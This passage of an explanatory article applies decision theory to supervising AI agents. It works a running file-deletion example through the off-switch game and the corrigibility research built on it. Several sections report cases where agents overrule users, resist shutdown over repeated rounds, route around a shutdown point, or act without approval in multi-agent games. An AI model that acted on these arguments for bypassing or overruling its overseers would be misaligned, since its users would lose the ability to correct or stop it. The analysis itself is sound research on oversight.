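*An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) extended the theory to *conditional sampling*, in which the time until the next look depends on the last reading. An observer who has just seen a pointer near its limit should look back sooner than one who saw it in the safe range. Equipment at the time could not record eye and pointer movements together. Eisma and colleagues later recorded both with 86 people and found that the chance of looking at a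 dial depended on its pointer's angle and speed, as conditional sampling predicts. Eisma, Hancock and de Winter conclude in *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* (2020) that Senders's models remain useful.

Carbonell's model, from the same period, adds the loss from missing something. The observer should look at the instrument with the highest risk, which is the probability that it has crossed its limit since the last look multiplied by the loss a crossing would cause. Suppose a user has left one agent alone for 10 steps, with a 2% error rate per step and 40 minutes at stake, and another for 30 steps, with a 0.5% error rate per step and 10 minutes at stake. The risks are about 7.3 and 1.4 minutes, so she should look at the first agent, even though she checked it more recently.

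In *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970), Sheridan gave a procedure for using expected payoffs to choose how long to wait between samples. The supervisor resets the controls after each sample, using the best information available. Before sampling, she considers every result she might see, works out what she would do in each case, and averages the payoffs. The value of inspection in the previous section comes from the same kind of calculation. *Supervisory sampling and control* reports an experiment in which participants predicted a fluctuating signal and paid for each sample. Their behaviour departed from the best strategy in several consistent ways.

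### Stopping while the evidence is still coming in

A user who watches continuously must decide at every moment whether to stop the agent now or wait for more evidence. This is an *optimal stopping* problem.

The classic solution for the simplest case is the sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. Suppose the agent lists the files it plans to delete, one per second. Recently edited files make up 30% of the list in a divergent deletion and 10% in a wanted one. The user keeps a score that starts at 1. She multiplies it by 3 for each recently edited file, because such files are three times as likely in a divergent deletion. For any other file, she multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

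She then chooses her error rates, say stopping 10% of wanted deletions and missing 20% of divergent ones. Wald's limits are then 0.8/0.1 = 8 and 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22. She stops the agent when the score reaches 8 and stops watching when it falls to 0.22. Two recently edited files at the start are enough for her to stop the agent, and six other files in a row are enough for her to let it continue. On average she decides after about 11 names. If she had to fix the number in advance, she would need 18 for the same error rates. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

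These are the error rates of the imperfect inspection in the previous section, so starting from p = 0.1 she ends up with the same beliefs, 0.47 when she stops the agent and 0.024 when she lets it continue. Her belief may pass the interruption threshold of 0.24 on the way to 0.47, and she may still do better to keep watching, because a few more seconds of reading lose her almost nothing while the agent is only listing files.

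#### When waiting does damage

Once the deletion has begun, waiting also lets harm build up. Suppose that p = 0.3 and that the user will soon see for certain whether the deletion is divergent, but that a share w of the damage will happen first. If it is wanted, she gains 10 minutes. If it is divergent, she loses 40w for the damage plus 2 for the interruption. Waiting is therefore worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × (40w + 2) = 6.4 − 12w.

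Halting the agent permanently is worth −2, so waiting is better as long as less than 70% of the damage happens while she waits. At p = 0.8, that limit falls to 7.5%. She should accept less damage in order to be certain when divergence is more likely.

A third option is to pause the agent, inspect, and resume if all is well. This takes 3 minutes whether or not the agent was right, and at p = 0.3 it is worth 0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 3 = 4. Pausing is better than watching if more than 20% of the damage would happen during the wait. This assumes the agent can easily recover from a stop. If a pause loses the agent's place in the task, watching becomes more attractive again.

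The result also depends on when the harm arrives. If an agent is deleting files one at a time, stopping it early prevents most of the damage. Sending an email does all its damage at once, so evidence that comes afterwards can't help the user decide whether to interrupt. Some users seem to allow for this. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, participants sometimes stopped an agent before it had done anything wrong, especially to avoid mistakes they could not reverse. The same problem arises with robots, since one wrong movement can damage the hardware. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) conclude that a system must ask for human help early enough to prevent failure, but selectively enough to limit the effort it demands of people.

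#### Delay between deciding and halting

An agent rarely halts the moment the user decides to stop it, because she has to find and press the button, and the software may finish its current command first. Suppose the agent in the example lists one file name per second for 20 seconds, then deletes all the files at once, without a backup. If a stop takes 3 seconds to work, she can use only the first 17 names. If she stops the agent when at least four of them are recently edited files, she catches 80% of divergent deletions and stops 8% of wanted ones. If a stop takes 10 seconds, she can use only the first 10 names. With a threshold of three recently edited files, she stops about as many wanted deletions (7%) but catches only 62% of divergent ones. A faster stop button therefore halts the agent sooner and also helps her decide more accurately, because she can see more names first.

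Delay works differently when the damage is gradual, because the benefit of stopping the agent then depends on how much of the action will be left when it halts. A longer delay therefore raises the human's threshold for stopping it, as a later start does. Once 95% of the damage occurs during the delay, stopping takes as much time as it saves.

A long delay can thus make a late stop pointless, and it makes an early decision more valuable. In a car travelling at 30 metres per second, a driver who needs two seconds to take over covers 60 metres before she can control the car. She has to decide based on what she can see 60 metres earlier, when she may have little reason to doubt the automation.

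### When the agent should act, ask or do nothing

An agent can also estimate whether the user wants an action and bring the decision to her. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described how a program could choose when to do so by comparing expected utilities. Its example was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something, using a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

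Each option's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user wants the action. Acting is best when she certainly wants it, and doing nothing is best when she certainly doesn't. Asking is second-best in both cases but can be best in between, and when it is, two thresholds separate the three options.

In the running example, let q = 1 − p be the probability that the user wants the deletion. Deleting at once is worth 10q − 40(1 − q), and doing nothing is worth 0. If the user inspects and gives the right answer, asking is worth 9q − 3(1 − q). The agent should do nothing when q is below 0.25, ask when it is between 0.25 and about 0.974, and delete above that. The upper threshold corresponds to p ≈ 0.026, the point at which the user would start inspecting without being asked. The two thresholds match because the agent in this calculation has the same payoffs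 and estimate of p as the user.

Horvitz stressed that the utilities change with the user's attention. If she is absorbed in other work and a question takes 5 minutes of her time instead of 1, the range for asking shrinks to 0.58–0.87. The agent then asks less often, but it also deletes more files without asking, accepting up to a 13% chance of divergence. *When Should Users Check?* adds that the rule covers single decisions, whereas in a long task an early error also affects later steps.

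The agent can avoid part of this trade-off by waiting for a better moment. LookOut waited longer before offering help with longer messages, because Horvitz found that people wanted more time to read them before accepting help. It could also learn the delay from an individual user's habits. In the running example, suppose q = 0.9 and the user is busy. Asking now is worth 3.8 minutes on average, and deleting at once is worth 5. If the agent waits until her break to ask, when answering takes 1 minute again, asking is worth 7.8, provided nothing else depends on the deletion in the meantime.

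## What changes when the agent anticipates the user's decision

Horvitz's assistant compared acting, asking and doing nothing. The value of asking depends on how the user will respond, and an agent that expects a bad answer may do better not to ask. In the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent that shares the user's payoff but is unsure what she wants does best to let her decide, provided she is rational. Later papers examine how well this result holds when the user makes mistakes, the agent's beliefs are wrong, questions take time, or other agents are present.

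### The off-switch game

The agent moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the user, which is worth U;
- propose the action and wait, which is worth U if she lets it go ahead and 0 if she stops it;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

U is the action's value to the user. She knows U, but the agent has only a belief about it. The user and the agent have the same payoff, and asking, inspecting and interrupting take no time. In the next section, the agent can know things that the user doesn't.

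In the running example, U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1. Deleting the files at once is worth 5 minutes on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, a user who always decides correctly allows the wanted deletions and stops the others, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 minutes. The agent therefore gains an average of 4 minutes by waiting instead of deleting at once, even though it is 90% sure that the user wants the deletion.

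The general proof is short. A rational user allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. That is never less than U, the result of acting, and never less than 0, the result of switching off. An option that is at least as good in every case is at least as good on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the average over the agent's belief. Waiting is strictly better if the agent gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative. An agent that would otherwise have acted gains the harm that the user prevents, here 0.1 × 40 = 4 minutes. An agent that would otherwise have switched off gains the benefit that she lets through.

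Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this reasoning is exactly analogous to the theorem on the value of information. In I. J. Good's 1967 version, someone who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. She can still do what she would have done without the evidence, and sometimes she will find something better. In the off-switch game, the evidence is the user's decision, which reveals whether U is positive or negative. At p = 0.1, a perfect inspection would also be worth those 4 minutes to the user herself if inspecting and interrupting took no time.

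The result depends on the agent's uncertainty about U. An agent that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting, and it loses if there is any chance that the user will decide wrongly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusions for a game in which the user first sends a message about her preferences and the agent estimates her utilities from it. If the user is fully rational, the agent never disables its switch. Under several models of imperfect rationality, it keeps the switch enabled only if it is uncertain about her utilities.

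In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, users gained most when the robot's uncertainty matched what its evidence warranted, so making agents as uncertain as possible doesn't serve users best. More uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but reduced the value of its work, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. An agent considering one deletion can only ask about it too often, but an agent choosing among twenty clean-ups with no idea which the user wants will also propose the wrong ones.

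### A user who makes mistakes

Suppose the user decides wrongly with probability e, whether or not she wants the deletion. Waiting then yields

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 40 = 9 − 13e.

Deleting at once still yields 5, so the agent should wait only if e is below 4/13, or about 0.31. Most users would be wrong much less often than that about a list of files, but this margin disappears as the agent becomes more confident.

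| Agent's belief that the deletion is divergent (p) | Best choice without the user | Value of that choice | Value of waiting for a user who never errs | Agent should wait if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Delete | 9.5 | 9.9 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | Delete | 5 | 9 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | Either | 0 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | Drop it | 0 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | Drop it | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |

At p = 0.2 the agent has no preference of its own, so any user who decides better than chance is worth waiting for. When the agent is nearly certain either way, only a very reliable user is worth waiting for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The right action is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

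#### Noisily rational users

A single error rate treats all mistakes alike, whereas a noisily rational user errs less when more is at stake. The usual model has her allow an action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where exp is the exponential function and β measures her irrationality (it has nothing to do with the decision criterion β used for inspections). If β is close to 0, she is almost always right. If it is very large, she is tossing a coin. At β = 10, she allows 73% of the wanted deletions and 2% of the divergent ones.

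Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse such a user when the agent's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The incentive to wait is then σ² multiplied by the average rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises with U, minus |μ| multiplied by the probability that she overrules the agent's best guess. The subtracted term is what the agent would lose if she overruled it at random.

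Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out exactly where the balance tips. The agent defers if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

The deletion in the running example has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 15, so the agent defers if 225/(2β) is at least 5, that is, if β is at most 22.5. At that limit, the user stops 39% of wanted deletions and allows 14% of divergent ones.

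To see why the formula holds, suppose that μ is positive, so that the agent would act if it did not wait. Waiting changes the result only when the user stops the action, so its advantage is the average of −U/(1 + exp(U/β)). Algebra turns this expression into −exp(−U/2β) × W(U), where

W(U) = U / (exp(U/2β) + exp(−U/2β)).

Multiplying a bell curve centred on μ by exp(−U/2β) gives, apart from a constant factor, a bell curve of the same width centred on μ − σ²/(2β). The advantage of waiting therefore has the opposite sign to the average of W under this new curve. W takes equal and opposite values at U and −U, so if the new centre is at zero, the average is zero and waiting is exactly as good as acting. If the centre is above zero, the average is positive and the agent should act. For negative μ, the mirror image of this argument applies to the choice between waiting and switching off.

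The largest |μ| at which the agent will defer is proportional to σ², so if the agent learns enough to halve its standard deviation, this limit falls to a quarter of its previous value.

The normal curve only roughly fits a deletion that is worth either +10 or −40. At p = 0.1 the error is small, with the formula putting the limit on β at 22.5 and a direct calculation putting it at 21.4. At p = 0.01, the formula gives 1.3 and the direct calculation gives 3.2. The normal curve describes a rare, large loss badly, so in this second case the formula understates how willing the agent should be to defer.

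#### Any belief and any pattern of errors

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the normal curve and the particular model of error. They replace the user who errs with a perfectly rational one whose goals are sometimes reversed. Chance first picks U and then decides whether she will maximise U or −U. With two options, picking the worse one for U is the same as picking the better one for −U, so her behaviour does not change, but both players now fit game theory's requirement of rationality. The agent's best choice depends on five numbers. Here they are for the running example, with the imperfect inspection from earlier (80% hits and 10% false alarms):

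| Number | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Probability that the user wants the action | 0.9 |
| Average value of a wanted action | +10 |
| Average value of an unwanted action | −40 |
| Probability that she decides correctly about a wanted action | 0.9 |
| Probability that she decides correctly about an unwanted action | 0.8 |

Waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 40 = 7.3 minutes, against 5 for deleting at once. The agent should wait because the expected harm the user would rightly prevent (0.1 × 0.8 × 40 = 3.2) exceeds the expected benefit the user would wrongly block (0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9). The last term of the theorem's displayed formula for waiting mistakenly uses the probability of a correct decision instead of a wrong one, but the proof uses the right probability.

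The five numbers are enough only if her mistakes are unrelated to how much is at stake. Suppose that wanted actions are worth 2 or 18 minutes, equally often, and that she wrongly stops a fifth of the small ones and none of the large ones. She allows 90% of the wanted actions, and their average value is 10 minutes, so the formula gives the value of waiting as 9 minutes per wanted action, when it is actually 9.8. The formula therefore undervalues waiting when the user is noisily rational, because such a user errs mostly when little is at stake.

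### Obedience and inference

In the off-switch game, the user's decision is final once the agent has chosen to wait. An agent could instead hear her decision and then choose whether to obey it. If the user errs 10% of the time, a stop raises the probability of divergence from 0.1 to 0.5. Deleting is worthwhile only when that probability is below 0.2, so the agent obeys. If she errs 40% of the time, a stop raises the probability only to 0.14, and the agent does better by deleting anyway. The agent switches from obeying to overruling her at an error rate of 4/13, which is also the rate above which it should not wait for her.

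In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) analyse robots that receive orders over many rounds and infer the human's preferences from them. They prove that the best possible robot acts on its average estimate of those preferences given all the orders so far. On average, this robot does at least as well as one that obeys every order, and it obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. The less rational the human, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, though it learns more slowly because her orders are poorer evidence of her preferences. In their simulations, obedience fell over time until the robot followed only the orders that were best.

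These results assume that the robot's model of the human is correct. When Milli and colleagues removed some features the human cared about from the robot's model, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and in some cases the human would have been better off with blind obedience. Similarly, a coding agent that cannot represent "a monthly script needs this" will tend to treat the user's objection as a mistake. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues also find that a simpler way of estimating preferences, which picks the preferences that make the human's orders most likely, errs on the side of obedience. With one technical restriction, a robot using this method follows the first order it receives whenever some set of preferences would make that order the best. They recommend approximations with this bias while robots' models remain imperfect.

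An agent also can't always infer a user's goal from her correct decisions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that if every action that is best under the user's real goal is also best under some other goal, the agent can't tell from one of those actions which of the two goals she has, however rational she is. For instance, a user who approves the deletion may want these files or all old files gone.

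#### Listening is not deferring

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that the analogy with Good's theorem is looser than it looks. The theorem concerns someone who sees the evidence and then chooses freely, whereas an agent that defers can't go ahead after learning that the user objects. In the running example, at an error rate of 40%, deferring is worth 3.8 minutes. Listening and then choosing freely is worth 5, the same as deleting at once, because the agent would delete regardless of what the user said.

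Neth's own example is an assistant that is nearly sure Alice wants an expensive hotel. It believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and deferring to her is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. If the answer is misleading with probability ε, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant should book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. The probability could plausibly be that high, because Alice might mishear the question, deceive herself or answer strategically.

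He also doubts that every agent would value the information. Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and agents built on them may avoid evidence because it might mislead them. Even an agent that maximises expected utility might not be certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly, since applying Bayes' rule exactly is computationally intractable in general. If it assigns any probability to revising them incorrectly, in some situations it should refuse free information.

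One reply is that an agent facing an unreliable user should not always defer. Neth grants that the assistant acts rationally given its beliefs. If its belief is accurate, Alice loses very little, because deferring would have gained her at most 0.5. His stronger point is about agents with inaccurate beliefs. The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify the user's preferences correctly. With a fallible user, whether the agent defers depends on its prior belief about those preferences, and specifying that prior correctly is presumably just as hard.

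In the running example, suppose the user errs 5% of the time, and the agent puts p at 0.01 when it is really 0.5. With that estimate, the agent waits only if the user's error rate is below 4%. It therefore expects waiting to be slightly worse than deleting, and deletes at once. This loses 15 minutes on average, whereas waiting would have gained 3.75.

### When the agent's beliefs are wrong

Designers can also make simpler mistakes, such as errors in the agent's own code, which Carey (2017) considers in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a class of games, including the off-switch game, in which a human and a robot share a payoff that only the human knows. An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

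In Carey's game, the human tells an AI system to choose between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One system in ten has a sign error and computes the value of the risky option as 2 + 52θ. Such a system values the risky option at 2 or more whatever θ is, so no order can change its choice. In one game out of twenty, the error coincides with θ = 1 and the result is −50. These games lower the average payoff by 2.5 per game, and no other game yields more than 2, so the human loses on average. A shutdown instruction doesn't help if the system decides for itself whether to follow it. A coding agent with the same fault would count a divergent deletion as a gain of 40 minutes and would therefore dismiss the user's objections as noise.

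If the designers instead force the system to obey a shutdown instruction, the human can ask for the safe option and then order a shutdown. This yields 1 with a sound system and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But the loss of 2.5 returns if a faulty system can find a route that avoids the point where the human is able to shut it down. Carey tests some remedies:

- With a large reward for shutting down, even a sound system shuts itself down, and the human gains nothing.
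- A reward equal to what the system would have earned by continuing works if avoiding the switch takes a little effort. It fails if avoiding the switch brings even a slight benefit.

Carey concludes that designers should add a small override module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the system is wrong. The system must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, a problem his games leave unsolved.

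In a comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post he wrote with Freedman, Gleave replies that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. But he sees a related problem. An agent that has learned all it can may have no uncertainty left, and then it has no reason to defer. This may be acceptable if it has learned the user's preferences correctly. But if it has wrongly concluded that the user loves vanilla ice cream, her plea for chocolate will not change its decision, because it may attribute the plea to a bias against admitting her real taste.

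A reader replying to the same post argues that wrong models are a more serious problem than irrational users. If an agent knows exactly how a user errs, it can correct for her errors. Someone who reliably said "stop" when she meant "go" would be as informative as a user who never erred. But the agent would have to interpret her answer, because deferring to it would give the wrong result every time.

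Carey's and Neth's objections lead to the same problem. An incentive to defer that comes from uncertainty is weakest when the agent is confident and wrong, which is when the user most needs to stop it. The user therefore has a reason to want a stop button that works regardless of what the agent has computed.

### Questions that take time, and tasks that go on

The off-switch game assumes a single round and no downside to asking the user. Freedman and Gleave relax both assumptions. Like Horvitz, they conclude that the agent should ask only when the answer is worth the user's time. They imagine a household robot that never does anything unwanted but is practically useless, because it asks whether to shut off before picking up a mug or rinsing a plate.

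When the game is repeated, the robot has a reason to resist being shut off. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions. It proposes one, and the user tells it to shut off. In a one-round game it would comply, because the order means that the action is harmful. With 99 rounds left, the other action might still be useful, so the robot does better to stay on, do nothing this round and propose the other action next. Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the user a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. If the user still chooses to shut the robot off, it can infer that the other action isn't worth taking either, and it has no reason to resist.

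Longer tasks also make her errors more likely, since a plan with many steps is harder to judge than a single action. The agent could ask about each small step, but the number of questions then grows with the length of the task. Even perfect supervision of the deletion is worth only 4 minutes, and ten half-minute questions would take 5. Small steps are also not always easier to judge. One reader pointed out that a person asked to approve individual bits sent over the internet would have no idea what the bits did.

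Freedman and Gleave take some comfort from how their agents fail. When they do not shut off, most of these agents pause or wait for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the action the user has just rejected. Such an agent fails the strict definition of corrigibility but may still avoid the worst outcomes.

### Several agents

Developers can run several agents on one project. Agrawal and colleagues ask whether agents that would each defer to the user alone still defer when they are together. In their game, each agent chooses to act, wait or switch off, without communicating or seeing the others' choices. The user knows the value of every combination of actions and is noisily rational. If two agents wait, she can let both act, either one alone, or neither. If one acts and the other waits, she can decide only whether the waiting agent acts. All the players receive the same payoff,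 but the agents may have different beliefs about what it will be.

An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others are switched off. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and if, in every Nash equilibrium where no agent randomises, waiting is at least as good for each agent as acting or switching off.

#### When the effects add up

If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, agents that would each defer to the user when alone also defer when together. A noisily rational user then chooses among the four combinations as if she were making two independent yes-or-no decisions, so the probability that she allows both actions is the product of the probabilities that she would allow each alone. Whatever the second agent does adds the same amount to each of the first agent's three options, so it can't change which is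 best. This holds for any number of agents and any beliefs. If each agent strictly prefers to defer when alone, all of them deferring is the only equilibrium without randomisation.

Two coding agents that clean up unrelated folders come close to this case. It doesn't fit two agents that each delete one of the last two copies of a file, because losing one copy is harmless but losing both is disastrous.

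#### An advertising example

Agrawal and colleagues' main counterexample has two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign, and a manager who can stop either. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the joint value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The manager's β is 1. Alone, each agent would defer, because 0.48 is below the limit of 1/(2 × 1) = 0.5. The table gives the payoff each agent expects, listing agent 1's first.

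| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 waits, agent 1 does slightly better by launching (0.41 against 0.39). If agent 1 launches, agent 2 also does better by launching (0.10 against 0.03). The only equilibrium without randomisation is for both to launch, although each would expect a higher payoff if both waited. An agent that waits risks the manager running only the other agent's campaign, which it expects to do harm. Launching its own campaign removes that risk.

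Such a failure can happen even when the agents agree. Agrawal and colleagues show that an agent that expects the other to go ahead defers exactly when the value its own action adds to the result passes the single-agent test. Suppose two coding agents each plan a deletion with a mean value of 5 minutes and a standard deviation of 15, and the user's β is 20. The limit is 225/40 = 5.6, so each would defer alone. Now suppose doing both deletions saves an extra minute because the project needs only one round of tests. Each deletion then adds 6 minutes on average if the other goes ahead. This is over the limit, so it is an equilibrium for both agents to delete without asking.

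Both examples start close to the limit, where a small change is enough to cause the failure. Agrawal and colleagues report the same problem with many other ways of combining values and regard it as the norm, but the supporting plots are in an extended version of the paper. The failure also depends on the user's mistakes. If she always chose the best combination available, waiting could never hurt an agent, whatever the others did, because it would only give her more combinations to choose from.

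The order of moves also matters. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that an agent moving first might credibly show that it is willing to wait. In the advertising example, this works for only one of the agents. If agent 1 visibly commits to waiting, agent 2's best response is to wait as well (0.40 against 0.39), and agent 1 gets 0.39, more than from any other first move. If agent 2 commits to waiting, agent 1 launches and agent 2 gets 0.03. Agent 2 does better by launching first, and in that case both campaigns run without the manager's approval.

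## What changes when the user and the agent know different things

In the off-switch game, the user always knows what the action is worth to her, and the agent knows nothing that she doesn't. A coding agent usually knows something the user doesn't. For example, it may have found a script that reads the files it plans to delete, while only the user knows whether anyone still runs the script. Three recent models change who knows what but keep the common payoff, so both players still want the same result.

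### Why an agent may avoid asking a rational user

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets the user and the agent each see part of the situation. It keeps the moves of the original game and assumes that asking takes no time and that the user is perfectly rational.

Their main example is also about deleting files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has code for deleting the files, and only it knows whether the code suits version 1.0 ("legacy") or version 2.0 ("modern"). The four combinations are equally likely. Modern code crashes a version 1.0 computer, while legacy code on version 2.0 fails without doing much harm. Not running the code is worth 0.

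| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks. The user then learns nothing about the code from being asked, so she has to decide based on averages. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. Over the four combinations, the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

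Both of these answers are wrong for legacy code. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code would gain 3, and approves on version 2.0, where it loses 1. Her reasoning is correct, but she can't see which kind of code the agent has. The agent therefore does better to run legacy code without asking, which gains 1 on average, than to follow her answers, which loses 0.5 on average. If the agent asks only about modern code, she can infer from being asked that the code is modern, and both of her answers are right.

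| What the agent does | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Runs legacy code, asks about modern code | 1.75 |
| Drops legacy code, asks about modern code | 1.25 |
| Asks about both | 1 |
| Asks about legacy code, runs or drops modern code | 0.75 |
| Never asks | 0.5 at best |

At the team optimum, the agent therefore sometimes acts without permission, even though asking carries no penalty and the user makes no mistakes. In the running example, the agent asked only after finding a script that mentioned the files, partly because each inspection took the user a minute. Here it asks selectively because, if it asked about everything, the user would learn nothing from being asked.

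The problem disappears if the agent can tell the user which kind of code it has. The user then approves exactly the two good combinations, the average rises to 2, and always asking is optimal. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one player knows everything the other knows, that player can make every decision without loss, even if neither knows the whole situation. In the original off-switch game, that player is the user. An agent that can tell her everything it has seen puts her in the same position. Conversely, if she can tell the agent everything she knows, it never needs to ask.

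But a coding agent may have read thousands of files, and a request that listed everything it had found would be useless to her, so most real requests are summaries.

### More knowledge, fewer asks

Giving either player more information never lowers the best joint payoff, because the players could ignore it and play as before. For the same reason, giving them more messages to choose from never lowers it either. Here, one arrangement is more informative than another if adding noise to what each player sees in the first would reproduce the second. The noise must be independent for each player or depend only on a shared random signal.

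Moving information from one player to the other can improve the result even if the two know less in total. Suppose an action gains 2 if two facts differ and loses 1 if they are the same. If the user knows one fact and the agent knows the other, the best average they can reach is 0.75. If instead the user learns only whether the facts differ, and the agent learns nothing, they can reach 1, because the user knows whether the action will gain or lose.

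How often the agent asks follows no such rule. In a variant of the file example, there are three versions of the operating system and two kinds of code, and all six combinations are equally likely.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user knows only the first digit of her version, the agent should ask about everything. She then approves only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If she knows the full version number, the agent should run code A without asking and ask only about code B, which she approves on versions 1.1 and 2.0. The average payoff is then 1.33, compared with 1.17 if the agent still asked about everything. A better-informed user can help avoid the −5 without giving up any of the gains, but only if she can rely on the agent to ask only about code B.

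Keeping information from the agent doesn't make it ask more either. Garber and colleagues describe an assistant that fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. If the assistant can tell whether the project has few, some or many bugs, it should ask when there are few or some. If it can tell only whether there are few bugs or more than a few, it should ask only when there are few.

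#### When the agent can send only a few messages

Suppose the agent can attach a label to an ask, but has fewer labels than kinds of code. The table below adapts an example from Garber and colleagues, with rescaled payoffs and one entry raised from 1 to 1.5 to break a tie. All twelve combinations are equally likely.

| | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| Machine 2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
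| Machine 3 | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| Machine 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Without informative labels, the agent should ask about everything. The user approves only on machine 4, where every kind of code works, and the average payoff is 2.5. With two labels, the agent can tell her whether it has code 1 or code 2, so she can approve code 1 on machine 1 and code 2 on machine 2. No label is left for code 3, and asking about it under one of the other labels makes that label less clear. The agent does better to run code 3 without asking, which gives an average of 3.29 instead of 3.25. With three labels, it should again ask about everything.

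| Labels available | Share of cases in which the agent asks | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One (no information) | 100% | 2.5 |
| Two | 67% | 3.29 |
| Three | 100% | 3.46 |

The payoff rises with each added label, but the share of cases in which the agent asks falls and then recovers. In the original family of examples, code 3 can be arbitrarily common, so with two labels that share can be close to zero.

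Messages from the user can have the opposite effect. In another of the paper's examples, letting her send the agent a single yes-or-no signal raises the best average payoff from 1 to 1.3, and the agent then asks in 40% of cases instead of 20%.

Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. Some of the margins are thin, such as 3.29 against 3.25, and a small penalty for acting without asking would reverse the choice. The examples still show that a developer can't judge an agent's communication by how often it asks. Garber and colleagues also argue that a user may have reason to mind when an agent skips an ask to maximise her payoff, because the payoff function may leave out some of what she wants. For example, if the agent runs legacy code without asking because the average payoff is +1, she loses the chance to object for a reason that the table omits.

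#### A user who ignores what an ask implies

In all these team optima, the user knows the agent's rule and draws the right conclusion when the agent asks. Garber and colleagues also consider a user who decides only from what she sees herself. One reason is that, in experiments they cite, people who could not coordinate beforehand reasoned just one or two steps about each other. Another is that finding the best pair of strategies is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every large game, whereas finding the agent's best reply to this simpler user is easy.

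In the original file example, the result is the same if the user ignores the fact that the agent asked. She still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, so the agent still runs legacy code without asking, and the average is still 1.75. The agent's reason for acting alone therefore doesn't depend on subtle coordination.

But giving such a user more information can make the result worse. Suppose there are three machines and two kinds of code, all equally likely. On machine 1 either kind gains 1, on machine 2 code A gains 2 and code B loses 3, and on machine 3 either kind loses 4. If the user can tell all three machines apart, she approves only on machine 1, because the average on machine 2 is −0.5, and the average result is 0.33. If she can't tell machine 1 from machine 2, she approves on both, because the average over the two is +0.25. The agent then asks about code A and drops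 code B, and the average result is 0.5.

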